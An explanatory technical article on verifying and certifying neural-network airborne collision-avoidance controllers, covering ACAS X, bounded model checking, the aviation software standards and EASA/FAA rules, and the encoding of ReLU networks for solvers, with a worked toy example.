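# Bounded model checking for certifying learned collision-avoidance controllers

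## What is a learned collision-avoidance controller, and what is bounded model checking?

An airborne collision-avoidance system is onboard equipment that tracks nearby traffic and issues a manoeuvre to avoid any aircraft that comes too close. It is the last layer of protection, after airspace design and air traffic control. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry one called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), whose decision logic is a large set of hand-written rules. Its intended successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), replaces the rules with a table of numbers computed in advance, and researchers have trained neural networks to stand in for that table. In this field, a learned controller is decision logic that a trained neural network computes. Bounded model checking examines such logic exhaustively, but only up to a fixed number of steps.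 A solver searches every behaviour of a model for a violation, and either finds one or proves that none occurs within that many steps.

### From rules to a table

TCAS extrapolates both aircraft along straight lines and alerts when the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance are both small. It then models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds with an acceleration of 0.25 g, and chooses the direction that gives more separation. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces the weakness of this design to its fixed assumption about pilots. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS instructed one crew to climb, but the pilot followed an air traffic controller's instructions to descend and hit a second aircraft whose crew was obeying TCAS. The rules could not detect that the pilot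 had disobeyed and reverse the other crew's instruction. Engineers later patched that case, but the patch does little for other unexpected responses.

ACAS X's designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward or penalty for each transition. The states are the relative position and speeds of the two aircraft. The actions are the advisories, the manoeuvres the system can command or recommend at one decision step, such as "climb" or "clear of conflict". A near collision carries a large penalty, while an alert, a reversal of direction or a demand for a steeper climb carries a small one. Since the next state may depend only on the present one, the state must also include the previous advisory so that the model can penalise a reversal.

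Dynamic programming solves the problem offline. The designers cut the state space into a grid, begin at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and work backwards in time. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the recursion, which reads as follows with $P$ for the transition probabilities:

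$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the score of advisory $a$ in state $s$, $R$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes the recursion converge. The finished table holds one score for each pair of grid state and advisory. For the vertical manoeuvres of the 2012 prototype, Kochenderfer and colleagues computed a table of about 300 MB in about 10 minutes on one processor thread. The system does no further optimisation in flight. Once a second, it estimates the state from its sensors, looks up the scores and issues the advisory with the best one.

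Some accounts of ACAS X, including MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, describe this as machine learning. The Air Current more precisely describes the learning as part of preparing the databases that the aircraft then carries. Those databases are tables that do not change in flight.

The family includes ACAS Xa, which gives vertical advisories to large commercial aircraft, and ACAS Xo, which adds modes for special operations such as parallel approaches. ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft and can also command turns. Other variants are for small drones (ACAS sXu) and helicopters (ACAS Xr).

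### Networks in place of the table

Turns made the table too big. The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu needs seven state variables: the distance to the intruder (the other aircraft), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time $\tau$ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that dynamic programming over these variables produces hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning the grid by a factor of 180 still leaves 120 million points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up over 2 GB. Any modern computer could hold that, but certifying aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted something that would run on hardware already in service, for which anything under about 120 MB would be small enough.

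They trained a network to approximate the table. It takes the seven variables as input and returns five scores, one for clear of conflict and one each for a weak or strong turn to either side. The network has six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters, and occupies 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. Decision trees, the best conventional alternative, chose a different advisory from the table in over 6% of states even at sizes near 100 MB, while the network did so in 2.02%. Part of the gain came from an asymmetric training penalty, which is larger for errors that could change which advisory is chosen.

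The single network was about 50 times slower than a table lookup, which is a serious problem when the system may need to evaluate up to 30 intruders within one second. Julian and colleagues therefore split it into 45 small networks of about 11,000 parameters each, one for each combination of $\tau$ and previous advisory. Only one network runs for a given state, so the running time fell to slightly below the table's, while total storage stayed about the same. A set of 45 ACAS Xu networks has since become a research benchmark, and *MUC-G4* (2025), a method for verifying compressed networks, still uses it.

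The first array of small networks used to compress the table was less safe than the table in 10 million simulated encounters, with a near-collision probability of 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴. After two changes to the training data, the networks' probability fell to 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, though they reversed direction somewhat more often than the table did. If every simulated encounter counts equally, the networks had about 21 fewer near collisions than the table in 10 million encounters, a difference better treated as parity than as an improvement. These averages don't show where the networks and the table disagree, or whether any of those disagreements are dangerous.

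All of these networks are copies of a table. A controller can also come from reinforcement learning, in which a network has no table to imitate and adjusts its parameters by trial and error in simulated encounters, guided by rewards much like those of the Markov decision process. An engineer can compare a copy with its table at each of the 120 million grid points and count the disagreements, but the table provides no reference between those points, where aircraft spend nearly all their time. A controller from reinforcement learning has no such reference at any point. The kind of safety check described below needs no reference for either controller, because it tests the controller against a statement of what must not happen.

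| System | Decision logic | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | Hand-written rules | – | In service, mandatory on large aircraft |
| ACAS Xa/Xo | Table | About 300 MB (2012 prototype) | Published standard |
| ACAS Xu | Table | Over 2 GB (horizontal logic, thinned) | Published standard |
| ACAS Xu networks | One large network or 45 small ones | 2.4 MB | Research |
| VerticalCAS | Nine networks | 103 KB, from a 1.22 GB table | Research, open source |
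| HorizontalCAS | 40 networks | – | Research, open source |

The systems with a published standard therefore use tables. Under ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, airlines can meet the existing international requirement with ACAS Xa or Xo instead of TCAS, but in January 2026 FlightGlobal still described ACAS X as intended to replace TCAS. VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS are simplified systems that Julian and Kochenderfer modelled on early versions of Xa and Xu because parts of the real family were not public. According to an article on the International Federation of Airworthiness website, modern implementations compress the table with deep neural networks, but this is best treated as unconfirmed. The engineering papers describe only prototypes, and in 2018 Julian and colleagues called neural networks in certified avionics "unprecedented".

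### One decision and a whole encounter

These systems all exist to prevent the near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same moment. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) describes this region as a flat puck around the aircraft that carries the system (the "ownship"). The puck has a radius of 500 ft and reaches 100 ft above and below the ownship, and no intruder may enter it. Both conditions must hold, so an airliner can pass 1,000 ft directly above another without an NMAC.

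The network maps a state to a score for each advisory. An advisory affects separation only through the motion of the aircraft, so the network alone cannot cause or avoid a collision. The controller and the motion form a closed loop. The network scores the advisories for the current state, the controller issues the one with the highest score, both aircraft move for one second, and the resulting state is the network's next input.

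Much of the early work on verifying these networks checked properties of a single pass through the network, such as whether it advises a strong right turn whenever an intruder approaches from the left. Solvers such as Reluplex, a tool for networks built from simple piecewise-linear units, can prove or refute such a property for a whole region of inputs at once. Julian and Kochenderfer call these properties sanity checks, since they do not guarantee safety over time. For example, a controller could pass them but advise left and right turns in alternate seconds against an intruder dead ahead. Either turn would be sensible alone, but alternating between them would keep the aircraft on course for the collision.

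Conversely, an advisory that would lead to a near mid-air collision if the pilot followed it throughout may be harmless, because the system can strengthen or reverse it a second later. Julian and colleagues call a state "safeable" under an advisory if a later change can still prevent the collision. Judging each advisory on its own would reject some safe controllers and accept some unsafe ones.

### Searching every behaviour up to a fixed step

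Chip designers had faced a similar problem. A circuit's next state follows from its current one by a simple rule, but the number of reachable states can be enormous, and a fault may appear only after a particular sequence of steps. Model checking, which dates from the early 1980s, automatically explores the states of such a system and checks whether they satisfy a formal property. The first programs listed states one by one and could handle a few million. Later programs stored whole sets of states in a compact graph called a binary decision diagram and could handle systems with more than 10²⁰ states, but for many designs the diagrams became too large to fit in memory.

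In 1999 Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, proposed a more modest question. Instead of computing all the reachable states, they asked whether a violation exists within $k$ steps, and wrote the question as one logical formula for a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values of the variables that make a formula true. For a safety property, which states that something bad never happens, the formula is

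$$I(s_0)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} T(s_i,s_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=0}^{k} \neg p(s_i)$$

The formula is true when $s_0$ is a permitted initial state, each state leads to the next by a legal step, and the property $p$ fails in at least one of the states $s_0$ to $s_k$. The transition relation $T$ defines which states may follow each state. The formula contains $k$ copies of $T$, and engineers call writing them out "unrolling".

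If the formula is satisfiable, the solver's values form a counterexample, which consists of a concrete start state and a sequence of steps that ends in the violation. If it is unsatisfiable, no such sequence exists in the model up to step $k$, the horizon of the check. For example, a counter might start at 0, add 1 at each step and be required never to reach 5. The formula is then unsatisfiable for $k = 4$ but satisfiable for $k = 5$, where the counterexample is the run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

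The counter has only one possible run, so a simulation would work equally well. The search is more useful when a state has several successors. *Bounded Model Checking*, a survey by Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), describes two programs that share a resource only one may use at a time, with two bits recording which of them is using it. From 00 either program may enter, giving 01 or 10. The survey then adds a faulty step from 10 to 11, where both programs use the resource at once, and at $k = 2$ the solver returns 00, 10, 11, the path that leads to the fault. Users normally start at a small $k$ and raise it, so the first counterexample they find is a shortest one, which makes it easier to understand.

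Carried over to aircraft, $I$ describes the encounters under study, $p$ says that there is no NMAC, and one application of $T$ is one turn of the closed loop. VerticalCAS shows what goes into $T$. If $h$ is the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, its value one second later is

$$h' = h + \dot h_{\mathrm{int}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ddot h_{\mathrm{int}} - \dot h_{\mathrm{own}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\ddot h_{\mathrm{own}}$$

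where one dot marks a vertical speed and two dots a vertical acceleration. The network's advisory limits the ownship's acceleration: under "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" it lies between 8.33 and 16.2 ft/s² until the aircraft reaches that rate. The intruder may accelerate by up to an eighth of g, upwards or downwards. Within those ranges the solver is free to choose, second by second, so it searches over every intruder and every response of the pilot that the model permits. A counterexample then consists of a starting geometry and a series of accelerations, which an engineer can replay in a simulator. Because these quantities are real numbers and not bits, the solver must reason about arithmetic as well as logic, and the network itself has to become part of the formula, which is a task of its own.

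An "unsatisfiable" result is reliable only if the method is sound, meaning that it never reports "safe" when the model contains a violation. Reluplex is sound and complete, so when it finds no counterexample to a query, none exists. Julian and Kochenderfer instead use an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If that set does not overlap the NMAC region, the modelled aircraft cannot enter the region. If it does overlap, the violation may not be real, because the overlapping states may be unreachable. Either way, the guarantee covers only the model, which excludes intruders that accelerate at more than an eighth of g.

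Simulation estimates how often NMACs occur. Julian and colleagues, for example, ran 10 million encounters, each with one geometry and one draw of sensor noise. Such samples can miss a fault that occurs only in a small region of the state space. A bounded check covers every case in its model, but it doesn't estimate how often violations occur, so a contrived counterexample counts as much as a common one. It also needs firm limits on the encounters and sensor errors it considers. Even the table had NMACs in about 1.5 of every 10,000 simulated encounters, so a worst-case search that allowed equally hard encounters and equally bad sensor readings could find a violation for any controller, good or bad.

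A bounded check guarantees less than a proof for all time. Showing that the counter was safe for four steps did not show that it was safe at the fifth. Biere and colleagues concede in their survey that in most realistic cases the method cannot prove the absence of errors, and they present it as a complement to the older techniques. It became popular because it finds faults quickly. Within three years of the 1999 paper, most of the relevant companies had adopted it, and Intel reported advantages over decision diagrams on typical designs from the Pentium 4. In those experiments the advantage held up to perhaps 60 or 80 steps. A collision-avoidance system decides once a second, so a horizon of 60 steps would cover a minute of flight, if a solver could check that many steps with a neural network in each one. Extending the guarantee past the horizon requires another argument, such as k-induction,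 which shows that a long enough run of safe steps always leads to another safe one.

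## What must be shown before such a controller may fly?

The company applying for approval (the applicant) must connect a bounded check, which concerns a model of an encounter, to the equipment on the aircraft that an aviation authority approves. This takes a series of evidence that starts with the harm a failure could do and ends with the compiled code in the avionics computer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept largely the same industry standards for each step. Those standards suit software that people write, and neither authority has finished adapting them to software produced by training.

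### From the harm to the assurance level

The top-level standards are ARP4754B, which describes how to develop an aircraft and its systems, and its companion ARP4761A, which describes how to assess their safety. Engineers begin by listing the ways each function could fail and how severe each failure would be. They treat a wrong advisory from a collision-avoidance system as more severe than a missing one, because a wrong advisory can turn a safe encounter into a collision. If the system stops issuing advisories, the crew lose their last layer of protection, but this matters only when another aircraft is already on a collision course.

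The severity then determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously developers must work on anything that could cause it. The table shows how these usually correspond for large aeroplanes. Its last column concerns structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests have run.

| Severity | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
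| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and each condition's own effect on its decision |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | Every statement |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | None |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | None |

The probabilities apply to equipment that breaks. Engineers know roughly how often a sensor or a power supply fails, and they can combine those rates in a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that together produce a hazard. Software doesn't wear out. A design error is present in every copy and takes effect whenever the software receives inputs that trigger it. Testing can hardly show that this happens less than once in ten million hours, which is more than 1,100 years. The committees behind the standards therefore gave software an assurance level instead of a failure rate. "Level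 B" means that the developers met the objectives for that level, not that the software has a failure probability of 10⁻⁷.

Manufacturers have generally developed TCAS II software to Level B, and a network that took over the whole decision logic would presumably need the same. Under ARP4754B, however, an applicant may develop two independent elements to Level C instead of one to Level B if a hazardous failure can occur only when both are wrong. A network and a separately designed monitor that can overrule it might qualify.

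A collision-avoidance system can work as designed and still allow near collisions, as the ACAS X table did in simulation. Designers express this performance as a risk ratio, which compares the collision risk with and without the system, and performance standards set out what the equipment must do. RTCA, the American body for avionics standards, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish these standards in matching pairs. DO-385/ED-256 covers ACAS Xa and Xo, and DO-386/ED-275 covers ACAS Xu. Both pairs include the algorithms and tables, so a manufacturer implements a given design and runs test encounters to confirm that its equipment reproduces the expected advisories. A manufacturer that replaced the table with a network would depart from that design and would have to persuade the certification authority that the result was equally safe.

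### Requirements, code and tests

Once the software has a level, its developers must meet the DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) objectives for that level, which number 71 at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must carry out many of the checks.

Developers describe the software at several levels of detail. High-level requirements state what the software must do. From Level C upwards, developers refine these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write source code without further information. A compiler then turns the source code into object code, the instructions that the processor runs. At each stage, developers record which items come from which. They trace from requirements to code to check that every requirement has code, and from code back to requirements so that reviewers can find functions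 that nobody asked for.

Testers then write test cases for normal and abnormal inputs and run them on the object code. They base the cases on the requirements rather than the code, because a test derived from a mistaken line would only confirm the mistake. They measure structural coverage afterwards. If the tests never ran some statement, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose, and the developers must find out which. Coverage can therefore reveal gaps in the requirements and tests, but full coverage was never meant to show by itself that software behaves correctly.

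The compiler can also introduce errors. At Level A, developers must separately verify any object code the compiler generates that does not trace directly to the source. Below that level, they rely mainly on the tests, which run the object code anyway.

### When a proof can replace a test

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use mathematical analysis in place of some reviews and tests. Airbus had used program proofs instead of unit tests for some of its avionics software before RTCA published the supplement in 2011. A bounded check is a formal method, so it does not need a new legal category, but it must satisfy the supplement's three conditions.

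The notation must be unambiguous, with a mathematically defined syntax and meaning, as the unrolled formula of a bounded check is. The applicant must also justify that the method is sound. This justification must cover the solver's implementation as well as the algorithm, because a solver that rounds its numbers could miss a violation that exact arithmetic would find. If nobody checks the solver's answer independently, the applicant must also qualify the solver as a tool under DO-330, another companion standard.

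Finally, the applicant must state and justify every assumption. A solver can prove that no NMAC occurs while the intruder keeps to the VerticalCAS limit of an eighth of g, but it cannot prove that real intruders stay within that limit. The applicant needs other evidence for that, such as recorded traffic or the performance limits of the aircraft concerned. For collision avoidance, this condition is likely to be harder to satisfy than the other two because the assumptions must describe other people's aircraft and how their pilots behave.

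Even with a proof that meets all three conditions, engineers must still run the software on its target computer to find faults in timing, memory or the connection to hardware, which a model of the logic leaves out. An applicant who replaces tests with proof also loses the check that structural coverage provides, so under DO-333 the applicant must show that the analysis fully covers each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or dead code.

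Completeness is a demanding standard for a learned controller. "No NMAC" is a precise requirement, but a controller could satisfy it by ordering an extreme manoeuvre whenever an aircraft came within ten miles. To exclude that, the applicant would need further requirements on unnecessary alerts, reversals and the strength of manoeuvres. The designers of ACAS X expressed these as penalties to trade off against one another, which are much harder to turn into true-or-false statements.

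### Why a trained network fits badly

The program that runs a neural network is short and easy to trace. It multiplies inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds them up, replaces negative results with zero and repeats this for each layer. A programmer could write low-level requirements for every line. But the same program would run a network that avoids collisions and one that causes them, because the two differ only in their weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that engineers cannot interpret these weights and so cannot trace them directly to requirements.

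Nobody wrote a separate requirement for each of the 600 million scores in the ACAS X table, but each score belongs to a known state and advisory, and an engineer who doubts one can recompute it from the published recursion. A network's weight affects the scores over large regions of the input space, so changing it to correct one advisory may alter others far away. If the network copies the table, the applicant can at least write one requirement for the whole function, that it choose the table's advisory. The applicant cannot do this for a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

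Structural coverage fares no better. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. A stricter tester could count each unit's replacement of negative values by zero as a decision, and demand tests in which the unit is active and tests in which it is zero. That would still reveal little. Take a toy network with one input $x$ and two units, whose output is

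$$y = \max(0,\,x-1) + \max(0,\,2-x)$$

and suppose the requirement is that $y$ never falls below 1.5. The tester tries $x=0$ and $x=3$, and gets $y=2$ both times. Between them, these two tests have put each unit in both of its states, which satisfies even the Level A criterion because each decision contains only one condition. Yet at $x=1.5$ the output is 1, and the requirement fails for every $x$ between 0.5 and 2.5.

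The tests missed the fault because behaviour depends on which units are active together. A network of $n$ such units has up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive units. Each of the benchmark ACAS Xu networks has 300 units, so the upper limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of those combinations can never occur, but no test campaign could cover a meaningful share of the rest. A solver given the toy formula would find the violation at once, which is the main reason for interest in formal methods here.

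SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), compared existing standards for software, hardware and systems with the way developers build learned models. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own. The committee did not propose discarding these methods. A network still runs as ordinary software on ordinary hardware, and DO-178C still applies to that software.

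### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA addresses the gap with learning assurance, its term for evidence that a trained model was developed and verified with adequate rigour. The applicant must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, and that the model handles small disturbances and inputs that were not in its training data. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements running down the left side and verification running up the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes the diagram a W.

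The objectives in that second V require applicants to document where their data came from and show that the data suit the intended use. Applicants must measure performance on data not used in training and give numerical bounds on how far performance may drop on new inputs. They must also show that converting the trained model into the version on the aircraft does not degrade it. Some of this is easier for a collision-avoidance network than for one that interprets camera images, since designers cannot list, for example, every possible runway in every kind of weather. Each of the 45 small ACAS Xu networks has only five inputs, all with known ranges, and the designers can generate a training example from the table at any grid point.

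The evidence depends on a declaration of where the model is supposed to work. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned component. For collision avoidance, the first might describe the airspace and the kinds of traffic, and the second the ranges and distributions of the network's inputs. (Car makers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle, which causes some confusion.) EASA tells developers to define these domains but not how, so Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, derived the network's domain from the system's for PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses networks to compress the tables. Their domain for the network is more detailed than earlier ones for the same use, but they acknowledge that their method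 meets only some of EASA's objectives and cannot support a complete safety case.

The declared operational design domain also matters for a bounded check, because the solver must be given an exact set of starting states. If that set is smaller than the domain, the proof does not cover all the declared conditions.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models from offline supervised learning, in which the developer trains the network on labelled examples and then freezes it, and only if the learned component contains no Level A or B items. EASA also refuses to lower the level merely because the network is one part of a larger system, which restricts the reductions that ARP4754B allows on the basis of architecture. For example, an applicant could not add a monitor to a Level B function and automatically treat the network as Level C.

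### Which European rules exist so far

Most of these expectations come from non-binding documents. EASA describes the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, as a set of usable objectives but not yet definitive guidance. The agency can apply these objectives to an individual project through a certification review item, which formally records how the agency and the applicant will settle an unusual question.

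Binding rules are still at the proposal stage. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it deliberately limited the criticality of the first systems and excluded learning during operation. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will connect the general framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. Until then, NPA 2025-07 does not give an equipment maker a complete route to approval.

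How the proposal applies also depends on how much authority the system has. EASA (2026) described the levels of authority to a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it may decide or act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. A network that recommends a climb to an airline pilot would probably count as Level 1. The same network on an uncrewed aircraft, carrying out avoidance maneuvers by itself, could count as Level 2 or Level 3, depending on whether a remote pilot has a realistic chance to intervene.

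EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It is the first EASA guidance to cover controllers trained by trial and error, but it is still a proposal for guidance, not a rule. EASA did not mention raising the cap on criticality when it announced the proposal.

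The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs and decisions. A proof that a network avoids every near mid-air collision in a model would not fully meet this objection, because a pilot still would not know why the network had ordered a descent.

### The joint standard

The committee's main project is a development standard, called ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE, that both authorities could recognise as they already do DO-178C. The committee presented the draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second was due in March 2026.

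ED-324 missed that date. In late October 2026, the web page of EUROCAE's WG-114 committee still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked examples are targeted for mid-2027, so early users may have to interpret the standard without them.

The first issue of the standard applies to models that developers train offline by supervised learning and do not change afterwards. SAE International and EUROCAE leave reinforcement learning to a second issue. EUROCAE lists a separate report on the gaps in the standard for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027. Because that report will identify gaps, usable requirements would presumably come later.

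The first issue of the standard also covers nothing above Level C, so applicants cannot use it if the required hazard assessment gives Level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee has not agreed on initial guidance for those levels. For a collision-avoidance network, this is a more serious obstacle than the delay. A network that copies the ACAS Xu table is eligible in technique, because it is trained by offline supervised learning, but the standard does not cover it if its function needs Level B, the level TCAS II software generally has.

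### One project at a time in the United States

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and a direction of work, but not detailed certification rules. The FAA advises applicants to use existing processes where they are adequate, and to start with low-criticality functions and move up as experience grows. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt, and will address the fixed kind first. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design the system.

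When the existing process does not cover a question, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, which records the problem and the agreed way of showing compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such case, in which Collins Aerospace built a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, with a compact neural network in place of a slower algorithm. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the data and training, and test results against the requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper that set out how this evidence could satisfy the rules.

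The case shows that an authority can accept a neural network within the present framework, although the account comes partly from Collins, where Cofer works. Collins chose a Level D function because little depended on it. A pilot can ignore a poor recommendation, and following one would probably just burn some extra fuel. DO-178C does not require low-level requirements testing or structural coverage at Level D, so Collins largely avoided two of the requirements that are hardest for a network to meet. A collision-avoidance advisory demands a response within seconds, and at Level B both requirements would apply in full.

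*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 US project, names collision avoidance as a promising use of AI and finds that people are still unsure how to certify it. The report recommends new AI-specific standards and more research, particularly on real-time monitoring and how people interact with AI. It also assesses ways to reduce risk, including run-time assurance, in which a simpler trusted monitor can take over from the learned controller in flight.

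### How the two approaches compare

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Learning covered | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance, not binding | Mainly offline supervised | AI Levels 1 and 2; no assurance Level A or B items at first |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rule; responses to comments pending in September | Supervised and unsupervised | AI Levels 1 and 2; capped criticality at first |
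| EASA Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Extends to AI Level 3 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft in late October | Offline supervised | Assurance Level C at most |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy, not a rule | Fixed models first | Low criticality first |

European applicants can read the objectives years before they need to meet them, and can design their data and training accordingly. However, EASA has to write general rules before it has much experience with approved systems, so some rules may prove unnecessary or miss what matters. The FAA learns from real products, and an applicant with a modest function need not wait for a general framework. But each agreement covers a particular case, so a company with a different function has much less guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest that both authorities publish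 more detailed papers on common uses, which would reduce this uncertainty.

The FAA and EASA also differ on which evidence they want most. The FAA has told industry that the draft joint standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the operational design domain. EASA is mainly concerned that the draft may arrive too late for its own rulemaking. The difference is one of emphasis, because EASA's objectives also include tests of the trained model and the FAA also reviewed how Collins had trained its network.

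In practice the two authorities are equally cautious, and neither has a general route for certifying a Level B network. A company that wants to sell in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence, and Bezzecchi and colleagues fear the cost could keep the technology off aircraft altogether. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June that the leaders of both agencies would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation.

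A bounded check evaluates the finished controller rather than the process that produced it, so it addresses the FAA's complaint about the joint standard fairly directly. An American applicant could propose such a check as part of an issue paper. In Europe, EASA is exploring formal analysis of neural networks as an acceptable means of compliance, along with run-time monitors and automatic test-data generation, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

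## How is a neural controller turned into a bounded check?

A bounded check unrolls a transition relation $T$ into a formula. For a neural controller, $T$ covers one second of the closed loop. Solvers work best when $T$ consists of linear constraints, which only add variables and multiply them by fixed numbers. Most of a network already has this form. The rest consists largely of either-or choices, which engineers express with binary variables, which must equal 0 or 1.

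### One unit as four inequalities

Each hidden unit in the ACAS Xu and VerticalCAS networks is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's values into $x = \max(0, z)$. The weighted sum is linear, but the maximum is not. If $z$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, one binary variable $\delta$ is enough to describe the unit exactly. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, use the standard encoding:

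$$x \ge 0,\qquad x \ge z,\qquad x \le u\,\delta,\qquad x \le z - l\,(1-\delta)$$

When $\delta = 1$, the last inequality becomes $x \le z$. Combined with $x \ge z$, this gives $x = z$, and $x \ge 0$ then means $z$ cannot be negative. When $\delta = 0$, the third inequality becomes $x \le 0$, so $x$ is zero and $z$ cannot be positive. For example, suppose $l = -4$, $u = 6$ and $z = 2$. Then $\delta = 1$ gives $x = 2$, while $\delta = 0$ would require $x$ to be at most 0 and at least 2, so the solver rejects it. Engineers call this the big-M method because constants that are large enough in magnitude (here $u$ and $l$) keep the inequality that does not apply from having any effect.

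If the bounds are too narrow, they exclude behavior the network can produce, and the check may wrongly report "safe". Bounds that are too wide don't affect correctness, but they slow the check because a mixed-integer solver begins by letting $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. When $z = 0$, the true output is 0, but this relaxation allows an output of up to 2.4 with bounds of −4 and 6, and up to 240 with bounds of −400 and 600.

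Tools therefore compute the bounds by passing the range of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer. In a longer journal version under the same title, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) express each bound as a formula in the inputs, because plain intervals don't record that two units depend on the same input. If these bounds show that a unit is always active or always inactive, it needs no binary variable.

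### An invented example

The following example is invented, and is far simpler than any real controller. The vertical separation $h$ between two aircraft starts anywhere from 0 to 50 ft. A controller with a single ReLU pushes them apart, and a disturbance $d$ alters the result a little each second:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(200 - h_t) + d_t, \qquad -1 \le d_t \le 1$$

A violation occurs if $h$ is below 100 ft when the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Suppose that this happens at step 7. The engineer unrolls the step seven times and adds the constraints $0 \le h_0 \le 50$ and $h_7 \le 100$. (Mixed-integer solvers do not accept strict inequalities, so this version also counts exactly 100 ft as a violation, which errs on the side of caution.)

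The solver finds a counterexample. The worst counterexample starts at $h = 0$, has a disturbance of −1 at every step, and ends at 99.1 ft. If the aircraft lose horizontal separation at step 8 instead, the lowest possible value is 108.2 ft, so no violation exists.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest $h$ (ft) | 0 | 19.0 | 36.1 | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.8 | 89.0 | 99.1 | 108.2 |
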